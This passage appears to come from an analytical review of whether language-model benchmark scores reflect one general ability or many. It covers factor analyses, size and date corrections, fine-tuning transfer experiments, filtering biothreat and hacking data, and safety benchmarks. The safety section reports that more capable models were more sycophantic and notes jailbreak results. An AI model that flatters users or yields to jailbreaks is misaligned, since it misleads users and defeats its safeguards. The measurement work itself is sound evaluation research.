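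Forecasts can still help an evaluator decide which tests to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second program to estimate how reliable each prediction was, using signs such as disagreement between methods and a lack of similar models. For the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, the median error fell to 1.8 points. An evaluator with a limited budget could skip some of the tests with reliable predictions and run those with the least reliable ones.

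All these methods work only if abilities stay correlated in new models as they were in past ones. A developer might sharply reduce a model's dangerous ability in virology by removing virology papers from the training data, or sharply increase its ability to exploit software by training it intensively on that task, with little change in its general scores.

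## Whether model size, release date and shared ancestry produce the general factor

Scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if the abilities behind them are unrelated. Suppose a model's mathematics score is the sum of a trend that depends only on release date and a separate part, and its coding score is the sum of the same trend and a different, unrelated part. Over several years of releases, the trend has a variance of 4 and each separate part has a variance of 1. The trend then accounts for 4/5 of the variance in each score, so the scores correlate at 0.80. Among models from a period a quarter as long, the trend's standard deviation is a quarter as large. Its variance therefore falls to a sixteenth, or 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The first principal component's share of the variance drops from 90% to 60%, although the separate parts haven't changed.

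To control for release date, analysts can subtract the score it predicts from each actual score, then correlate the differences. In this example, the correlation is zero. Analysts can do the same for model size or ancestry.

But the trend could also be a real general ability that improves every year. That would produce the same correlations, and correcting for release date would remove the ability too. So if a correlation disappears after such a correction, we can't tell whether it reflected a general ability. A correlation that remains is more informative, because date, size or ancestry can't fully explain it.

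### Model size

Kearns argues that earlier studies mistook model size for an ability. The comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, and Kearns suspects that Ilić and Gignac's "artificial general ability" also reflects size. Ordinary factor analysis has no term for size, so any effect that size has on all the scores ends up in the largest factor. The first component in observational scaling laws has the same problem.

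Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds a second equation to the factor model x = Lf + e:

f = w log(n) + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, w sets how quickly each ability rises with size, and ε is the part of a model's abilities that its size doesn't predict. Kearns also straightens the scores before fitting, because they flatten out near chance and near 100%. Each score x becomes

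β + (1/α) log((x − c) / (1 − x))

where c is the score from guessing, and β and α are the difficulty and discrimination of the task. This is the item response curve run backwards. On a task with two options, with α = 1 and β = 0, a score of 75% becomes 0, 95% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 3.9, so the last few points count for more.

Kearns tested whether model size produces the general factor, using the scores of 4,395 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask, and after Kearns subtracted its effect, the average correlation was still 0.48. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which still accounts for about half the total variance. Both figures should have fallen much further if the general factor reflected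 only size.

Kearns then fitted five factors, with and without the straightening and with and without size:

| Scores | Size in the model | Largest factors, as shares of the shared variance | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Straightened | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Straightened | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor disappears when Kearns straightens the scores, and adding model size afterwards changes almost nothing. The table therefore doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that modelling size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. Adding size does improve AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, but this mostly shows the undisputed point that a model's size helps to predict its scores.

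The three factors don't rule out a general ability either. Kearns allowed them to correlate, and model size explains 38–55% of the variance in each. Model size alone would therefore make the factors correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

Kearns describes the three abilities by the subtasks that load on them and the size at which they appear:

- The earliest covers counting objects, looking things up in a table, parsing dates and Boolean expressions, and recommending films.
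- The next loads strongly on detecting sarcasm, recognising humorous changes to names and judging causes, and moderately on logical deduction.
- The last appears mostly in the largest models and covers keeping track of things over several steps, such as objects that people keep swapping.

This list is plausible, but it also runs from easy to hard, so difficulty may explain part of the grouping even though Kearns linearized the scores. Maimon and colleagues suspected the same of two of their tests.

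Kearns also compared the structured capabilities model's predictions with those of two alternatives. For each subtask, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted the held-out subtask on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the remaining 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask, on working out when someone was free.

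As the third figure shows, other benchmark scores predict performance far better than model size does. If the general factor reflected only size, those scores would add little to the prediction. Size matters a lot, as Hardy and colleagues also found when they related it to their general factor, but models of the same size still differ in ways that show up across subtasks.

Size can still create a good part of the correlation between quite different abilities. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of size explained 81% of the variance in models' memorised factual knowledge and about 50% of the variance in their linguistic competence. Size alone would make the two correlate at about 0.64 if nothing else linked them. Knowledge scores also rose twice as fast with size as linguistic scores, but this is weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because a point on one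 test needn't equal a point on the other.

### Release date

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so studies of those models use release dates. Krakauer divided models into four periods and ran a principal component analysis within each, on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
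| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of *G*. On this account, developers at first all trained larger models on more text, and later began to specialise in long reasoning, tools and code.

The last row has only four models, too few for parallel analysis. In the groups where Krakauer could run it, with 10,000 shuffles per group, it kept only the first component. Small groups also inflate the first component's share. By a rough calculation, four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a share of about 60% in a group of four models, so 64% is almost no evidence of how strong a general factor is. The best models were also scoring above 90% on several of these tests by then, and differences between scores that high are largely noise.

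The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it needn't mean specialisation. Krakauer argues that a trend over time can't explain it, because models hardly improve within a six-month period. That is reasonable for the third period, but the second lasted thirteen months and included both GPT-4 and the much weaker Llama 2 70B Chat. This wide spread of overall ability could have raised that period's share, as in the example with the trend.

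Krakauer ran a better test, correcting directly for release date across 19 models and five benchmarks (the same four plus GPQA Diamond). A straight-line trend over time accounted for 47–72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing it lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, whereas in the example the correlation fell to zero. Progress sped up in 2024, which a straight line can't capture, so the trend may still account for some of the remaining correlation, but probably not most of it.

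Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the correlations that remained between the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic, though Krakauer takes it as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and five quantities of equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The positive correlations are more useful. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), whereas the usual labels would group MATH with GSM8K as mathematics benchmarks.

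Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, ran a similar analysis on newer models and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The data cover 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's July 2026 results. Release date explained about half the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of Zhu's threshold of a 15-point drop. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop.

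The first factor's share of the variance also depends on how the analysis is done. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points. Among the 58 configurations whose training computation is known, the drop was 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone, but only 9.3 after adjusting for both date and computation. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variance they have in common, but adjusting for a second predictor can't put variance back into the scores. The share can still rise because it is a ratio, and the variance outside the first factor may have shrunk proportionally more.

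Two of Zhu's other results don't depend on the share. First, parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after the adjustment, so four benchmarks of professional work and tool use didn't form a separate factor. They separated only when Zhu extracted three factors, more than parallel analysis supported. Second, predictions from release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance in scores on those four benchmarks, while the plain average of a model's other scores explained 77%. So a model that is ahead of its contemporaries on some benchmarks tends to be ahead on others.

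Date doesn't affect every ability equally, though. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that developers could reach with a given amount of training computation. The researchers estimated these limits from earlier models and tested them on later ones. The limits still held closely on four of the six benchmarks, but the highest achievable score in mathematics kept rising. If newer methods had raised one general ability at a given amount of computation, the limits should have risen together. The rise in mathematics could reflect better mathematical training or more practice on similar problems.

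### Shared ancestry

Shared base models can also create correlations. Across forty fine-tuned versions of a strong base model and forty of a weak one, mathematics and coding scores will correlate even if fine-tuning changes them independently, because versions of the strong model score higher on both.

Ancestry predicts much of the variation in scores. *PhyloLM* (2024) estimates how closely models are related from the similarity of their outputs. These distances predicted about 48% of the variance between models on the Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks. Predicted and actual scores also correlated within families, at 0.64 on average, so the method detects more than differences between families. Close relatives often have similar sizes and training data, so the 48% can't be attributed entirely to ancestry.

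In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treated the base model as a common cause of all the scores and compared only models with the same base, which also holds size and initial training constant. They identified the base of 3,360 models on the second leaderboard. When they analyzed each of the eight most common bases separately, the first principal component explained between 63% and 91% of the variance, compared with 76% on the whole leaderboard.

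That result may not show that the general factor survives when ancestry and size are both fixed. Fine-tuning changes scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, much more than scores on the other tests, so the largest component among models fine-tuned from the same base could be mostly IFEval.

Jin and colleagues went further and tried to infer which abilities affect which. Their method has four steps:

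1. For each base, find combinations of the six scores that vary independently of one another. These stand for separate influences on the fine-tuned models, such as more instruction data.
2. Look for three abilities that determine the benchmark scores in the same way for every base.
3. Put the abilities in an order in which each depends only on earlier ones and on one influence of its own: z₁ = ε₁, z₂ = a·z₁ + ε₂, and z₃ = b·z₁ + c·z₂ + ε₃. The strengths a, b and c may differ between bases.
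4. Try every way of matching the influences across bases, and keep the one that leaves them closest to independent.

The result was a chain from general ability (mostly BBH and MMLU-Pro) to instruction following (IFEval) to advanced mathematics (MATH). The link from instruction following to mathematics was about 0.3 for the two Llama base models and 0.5 to 0.6 for the two Qwen base models. The direct link from general ability to mathematics was near zero or slightly negative.

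This ordering needs strong assumptions. Scores must be weighted sums of the abilities, with the same weights for every base model. The influences must be nearly independent and must not follow a bell curve, or the first step can't separate them. Independence is the hardest assumption to believe, because a developer who collects good instruction data will often collect good mathematics data too. The method could mistake that habit for an effect of one ability on the other. The "instruction following" ability is also partly a mathematics score, because its formula gives MATH a weight of 0.77, close to IFEval's 0.93. Part of its link to the mathematics ability may therefore come from the MATH score counting toward both.

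The evidence covers only four base models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B). Jin and colleagues dropped a fifth, Qwen2-7B, because the other four fitted their statistical model better without it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, they report that when they included two smaller base models, the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, although the link from instruction following to mathematics held.

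They also checked that link by fine-tuning models on about 500 instruction-following examples:

| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Jin and colleagues regard this as support, but the support extends at most to the Qwen models. Llama 3 8B gained 38 points on IFEval, which under the fitted link implies a gain of roughly ten points in mathematics, but its mathematics score did not rise. Even the Qwen models' gain in mathematics may come from writing answers in the required format, and Jin and colleagues warn that better MATH scores can partly reflect better instruction following.

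Another of their findings connects ancestry with date. The main components for models uploaded in 2022 and 2023 resemble each other, as do those for 2024 and 2025, but the components change sharply between 2023 and 2024. They cite earlier research that found training on benchmark-like tasks became more common after November 2023. A general factor found in models from before the change may not be the same as one found in models from after it.

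### One deep ability or many bought separately

A good deal of common variance remains after all these corrections, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this one ability, which raises every score. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes completely separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

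Correcting for model size and release date doesn't show which of the two worlds we are in. In the contingent world, a developer with twice the budget can buy twice as much training data in every field, and its models will outperform others of the same size and date on everything. The correlations that Krakauer and Zhu found after removing the effect of date would therefore appear in either world.

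Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view. It cites the second component, on which Claude models stood out, as a sign that Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't automatically produce exceptional mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, to be stronger evidence, since that spending would be wasteful if any good training improved performance on every task. But the specialised data might still bring broad improvements. Training has produced both narrow and broad abilities in the past. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models, trained on loosely filtered web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

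Epoch AI doesn't use some relevant evidence in the leaderboard data. Jin and colleagues estimated the average effect of fine-tuning on each benchmark, adjusting for the computation used in initial training. IFEval scores rose by 13.9 points and MATH scores by 3.7, while GPQA scores fell by 2.2 and MMLU-Pro scores by 4.4. If one ability determined all the scores, they should have moved in the same direction. Jin and colleagues caution that people may choose different base models for different purposes, which would bias these estimates, but the difference between IFEval and MMLU-Pro is large. This difference counts against the strict version of the deep world, at least for fine-tuning.

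The earlier stage is hard to explain in the strict contingent world. Larger models improve on sarcasm, date arithmetic and logic puzzles even when no one trains them for each of these separately. A defender could reply that web text contains some examples of nearly every task, so training a larger model on more of it improves many abilities at once.

Epoch AI proposes a test to distinguish the deep world from the contingent one: find a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for, and check whether scores on it follow the general component. They should in the deep world, while in the contingent world a model's general level would poorly predict its score. Such a benchmark is hard to find because developers don't disclose their training data and outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get attention when the top models do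 badly on them, which would make the well-known ones a biased sample.

Developers' choices could provide another test. If a company stopped spending on one field, such as law, while its models kept improving elsewhere, the deep view predicts that their legal scores would keep rising, and the contingent view predicts that they would stall. Outsiders seldom know about such decisions, but researchers can run the same kind of test by training a model on one ability and measuring what happens to the others.

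## Training experiments that change one ability

Training might change one ability without changing another, even if the two correlate almost perfectly across released models. To test this, researchers train a model further on mathematics only, then compare it with the original on everything else. The two versions have the same size and initial training, so any difference larger than noise must come from the extra training.

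### Double dissociation

One such experiment can't show that two abilities are separate. If mathematics training raises mathematics scores but not coding scores, there may still be only one ability, which rose a little, and a coding test too hard to register a small rise. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they study brain injuries, and they deal with it by looking for a double dissociation. This means that one intervention changes the first ability but not the second, and another intervention changes the second but not the first. For language models, the scores would look like this:

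| Model | Mathematics test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% |
| After mathematics training | 70% | 50% |
| After coding training | 50% | 70% |

A single ability can't explain this table. Both kinds of training would have raised it, and the one that raised it more would have raised both scores. This argument fails if one intervention raises scores and the other lowers them. For example, the original model might score 0% on a very hard mathematics test and 100% on a very easy coding test. Raising a single ability would then change only the mathematics score, and lowering it would change only the coding score.

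Even a real double dissociation may involve abilities other than the ones the labels name. If mathematics training only taught the model to put its final answer where the scoring program expects it, and coding training only taught it to finish its code properly, the results would look the same. Researchers therefore need several tests of each ability, in different formats.

### Training on mathematics alone

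Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and training made the ones with correct final answers more likely.

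Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reinforcement learning on problems from the same collection, with the same Qwen model and with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives scores before and after, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
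| MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
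| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

In both studies, mathematics training improved Qwen's coding and science scores, which is evidence against fully separate abilities in that model. Gemma's coding score hardly changed, but its mathematics scores rose by only two or three points, so that experiment provides little evidence about whether gains in mathematics transfer to coding.

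A single general ability predicts equal gains in mathematics and coding, while separate abilities predict no change in coding. Qwen's results fall between these predictions. On the log-odds scale used in item response theory, its LiveCodeBench score rose 23–33% as much as its scores on the two mathematics tests. But in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised HumanEval, a coding test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, and MATH500 only from 71.6% to 79.8%. On the same scale, coding gained almost three times as much as mathematics. A change in log-odds equals the change in ability multiplied by the test's discrimination, so these ratios could differ just because some tests respond more sharply to ability than others.

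Huan and colleagues devised a measure of transfer, the Transferability Index, which divides the average percentage gain on a group of benchmarks by the average percentage gain in mathematics. They applied it to more than 20 open models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. That may well be right, but a single benchmark or a small gain in mathematics can inflate the index. Their own reinforcement-learning model had an index of about 80 for reasoning outside mathematics. This would have been about 15 without ACPBench, where the model's score rose sixfold from a very low start. One of their fine-tuned models had an index of 741.5, even though it got worse at LiveCodeBench and HEAD-QA, because its gain in mathematics was tiny.

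### Answer format

The ACPBench gain is probably not a gain in planning either. The untrained Qwen model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other, so differences in how the researchers ran or scored the test changed the result by about 44 points. After training, the two versions scored almost the same (65.4% and 66.1%). Most likely, the untrained model's answers in the first study were often correct but not in a form that was counted, and mathematics training fixed this.

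Training can also make a model stop following the format a test requires. Cheng and colleagues describe a question from a tool-use test in which the model had to request facts about axolotls with a single tool call. Qwen did this correctly before mathematics training. After the training, it made the same correct call but then asked for the output, simulated the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so it failed. Qwen's score on the whole test fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6% after training on the same problems.

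Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest splits between categories. In Huan and colleagues' study, the model that imitated long solutions rose from 13.0% to 52.0% on AIME 2024 but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. It also fell from 27.9% to 25.0% on OlympiadBench, which is another mathematics test. Scores moved in opposite directions even within mathematics, so the split between AIME and LiveCodeBench doesn't by itself show that mathematics and coding are separate abilities.

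Cheng and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, both Qwen and Gemma scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which uses yes-or-no questions. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the models must have failed to produce answers that the scoring program accepted. Both also scored 0.0% on a science test where the researchers capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which may not be enough for a model that has learned to reason at length.

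Format doesn't explain all of the 8-point gain in mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to around 20%, and that even before training only 1.8% of answers were correctly reasoned but in the wrong format. This error analysis doesn't cover the 24-point gain in coding. Training on chat raised scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by 23.8 points and training on questions from the web raised them by 25.7, about as much as training on mathematics did (24.4). Since three such different kinds of data had similar effects, the cause is probably something they have in common, such as practice at writing out a complete answer, rather than anything specifically mathematical.

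### Using an ability more often

A higher score can also mean that a model has become more reliable at something it could already do. Cheng and colleagues tested this by sampling 1,024 answers to each problem. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved 25. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

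A language model also sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The untrained model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the trained one used 2.66. About an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question, though it might have appeared with more attempts.

Based on this, Cheng and colleagues propose a simplified mathematical model in which a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose training on one problem changes the log-odds of picking some strategy. For a different problem, the change is

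change on the new problem = c × change on the training problem

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Say training raises the chance of working step by step from 50% to 90%, so the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1. With c = 0.5, the odds on a new problem go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the chance of working step by step there rises from 50% to 75%. If the new problem needs step-by-step work and the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 50% to 75%. If the new problem needs a short direct answer, success falls from 50% to 25%.

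In both cases the model is exactly as good at each strategy as before. This toy model plausibly explains why the same training helped Qwen and hurt Gemma on several tests, though the experiments don't test its assumptions directly. It also means that opposite changes in two scores could come from a habit that suits one test and not the other, rather than from two abilities of the kind that benchmark labels suggest.

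### Transfer that runs one way

A double dissociation between mathematics and coding would also need a run in which coding training raises coding scores and leaves mathematics scores unchanged. The closest experiment by Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training and kept the number of training steps the same. Compared with training on mathematics alone, this raised the score on CodeContests, a test of contest programming, from 23.6% to 30.2%. Contrary to a dissociation, mathematics scores rose too. The AIME 2024 score rose by more than the CodeContests score, from 33.1% to 46.2%, and scores on two other mathematics tests rose by six or seven points.

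*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) did find a difference between mathematics and coding, on the narrower task of choosing the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics answers improved the choice between programs, but training on programs gave only small and unstable gains in mathematics. Coding skill may be partly separate, or the coding training may have been weak, since it improved coding less than the mathematics training improved mathematics. The researchers suggest that one reason for the weakness is that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, so the training sometimes rewards wrong answers.

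In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its score on MATH500. Science scores improved somewhat after training on other subjects, but logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles.

The logic result is evidence against a single general ability but doesn't rule it out. Mathematics training might have raised that ability only slightly, enough to show on MATH500 but not on a harder logic test. A simpler explanation is that success on MATH500 depends mostly on habits that any reasoning practice teaches, while the logic and puzzle tests also require specific skills. In that case, "mathematics" would be a poor name for what MATH500 gains measure in a model like this one, though "logic" might describe the logic test more accurately.

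The evidence that knowledge is a separate ability is a little stronger. HEAD-QA scores changed by less than three points in every run in the table, even when mathematics scores rose a lot, and mathematics problems don't contain medical facts. However, Cheng and colleagues scored HEAD-QA by the probability the model gave each option, so the model couldn't write out its reasoning. Better reasoning could therefore hardly have raised the scores, even if it would help a model that could write it out.

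### Removing biology from the training text

Researchers can also take an ability away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The researchers used some of the remaining text twice when training the filtered models, so that all models trained on the same amount of text.

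They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that never shows the model the options side by side. In that version, they check which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

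On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of common sense and reading, or on 53 of MMLU's 57 topics (all but virology, medical genomics, and high-school and college biology). A drop in general ability large enough to reduce the biology score to chance should have lowered some of these scores too, so a single ability explains the results poorly.

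The study separates stored facts from reading comprehension, but it doesn't separate reasoning about biology from reasoning in general. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, so they could still use facts they had never learned when the abstract supplied them. This matters when evaluating a model that can search the web. But the researchers had asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract, so answering them required reading and not much biological reasoning. A model of this size and training probably has little scientific reasoning ability to lose, and none of these tests asked it to plan an experiment or work through a long problem.

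### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar on a far larger model, but targeted a skill instead of a body of facts. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as the earlier model K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. As this post-training increased, the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

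Moonshot compared the result with a version trained on the full data, using its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
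| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks, or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, the models solved 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks. Removing the security data then lowered the score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released model is much too large to be chance.

The comparison is therefore better evidence about what remained than about the effect of the removal. Even if the drop is real, most of the improvement over K3 happened without the security data, presumably because finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading code, running tools and persisting through many steps, all of which the general training improved. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, and K3 had presumably already learned a good deal about security from its initial training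 text. Filtering from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might have had a larger effect.

The released model still seems good at general coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot AI's internal test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. But neither Maier nor Constantin gives a coding score for the version with the security data, so we can't tell whether removing that data lowered coding ability too.

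Testing for a double dissociation between hacking and coding would require those missing scores and a third version of the model, trained on the security data but not the general coding tasks. If exploiting software depends mostly on general coding skill, that version should do much worse on the hacking test than the model Moonshot released.

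## What safety benchmarks measure

The label "safety" covers a more varied set of tests than "mathematics" or "coding". Some safety benchmarks check whether a model refuses to help with a crime. Others check whether it repeats stereotypes, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, or whether it contains knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A new model may score better on one of these tests because its developer made it safer, or simply because it is more capable.

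### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested which safety scores rise with capability alone. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of a set of models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and BBH, and standardise each column.
2. Use the first principal component as each model's capabilities score. For 26 chat models, it explained 71% of the variance.
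3. Turn every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and compute its rank correlation with the capabilities score.

| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
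| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 0.62 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology, chemistry, cybersecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

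Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a capability gain as progress on safety.

They compare these figures with 0.68, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. That baseline is too low, because the first component averages out what is peculiar to each benchmark and so correlates with the benchmarks more closely than they correlate with each other. A component that explains 71% of the variance typically correlates with its own benchmarks at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA measure capability about as well as the capability benchmarks do, while Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, also measures something else.

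A test's purpose was a poor predictor of whether its scores would follow capability. In the bias benchmark BBQ, the ambiguous questions leave out information needed to answer, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. BBQ includes disambiguated questions, which supply that information, only for comparison. Ren and colleagues found that developers nonetheless report scores on the disambiguated questions as evidence of safety, although those scores mostly follow capability.

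The two usual measures of calibration also differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. The first, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, has a correlation of only 0.20. The second, the Brier score, has a correlation of 0.96 because it also penalises uncertainty that matches the model's accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier penalties are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

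A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark a good test of safety, since random scores would also correlate weakly with it. With 26 models, the 95% interval around the jailbreak correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.63 to 0.08, so it is unclear whether the more capable models were easier to jailbreak. The sycophancy result is clearer, as the more capable of these models more often told users what they wanted to hear.

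Ren and colleagues correctly say that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because making a model more capable doesn't improve its safety score. But WMDP still ranks ordinary models largely in reverse order of capability.

### Two axes and an arbitrary sign

In *Safetywashing*, the researchers decided beforehand which benchmarks counted as capability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, infers this from the data. It applies multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six are the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues analysed, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. The program received no labels showing which group each benchmark belonged to. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

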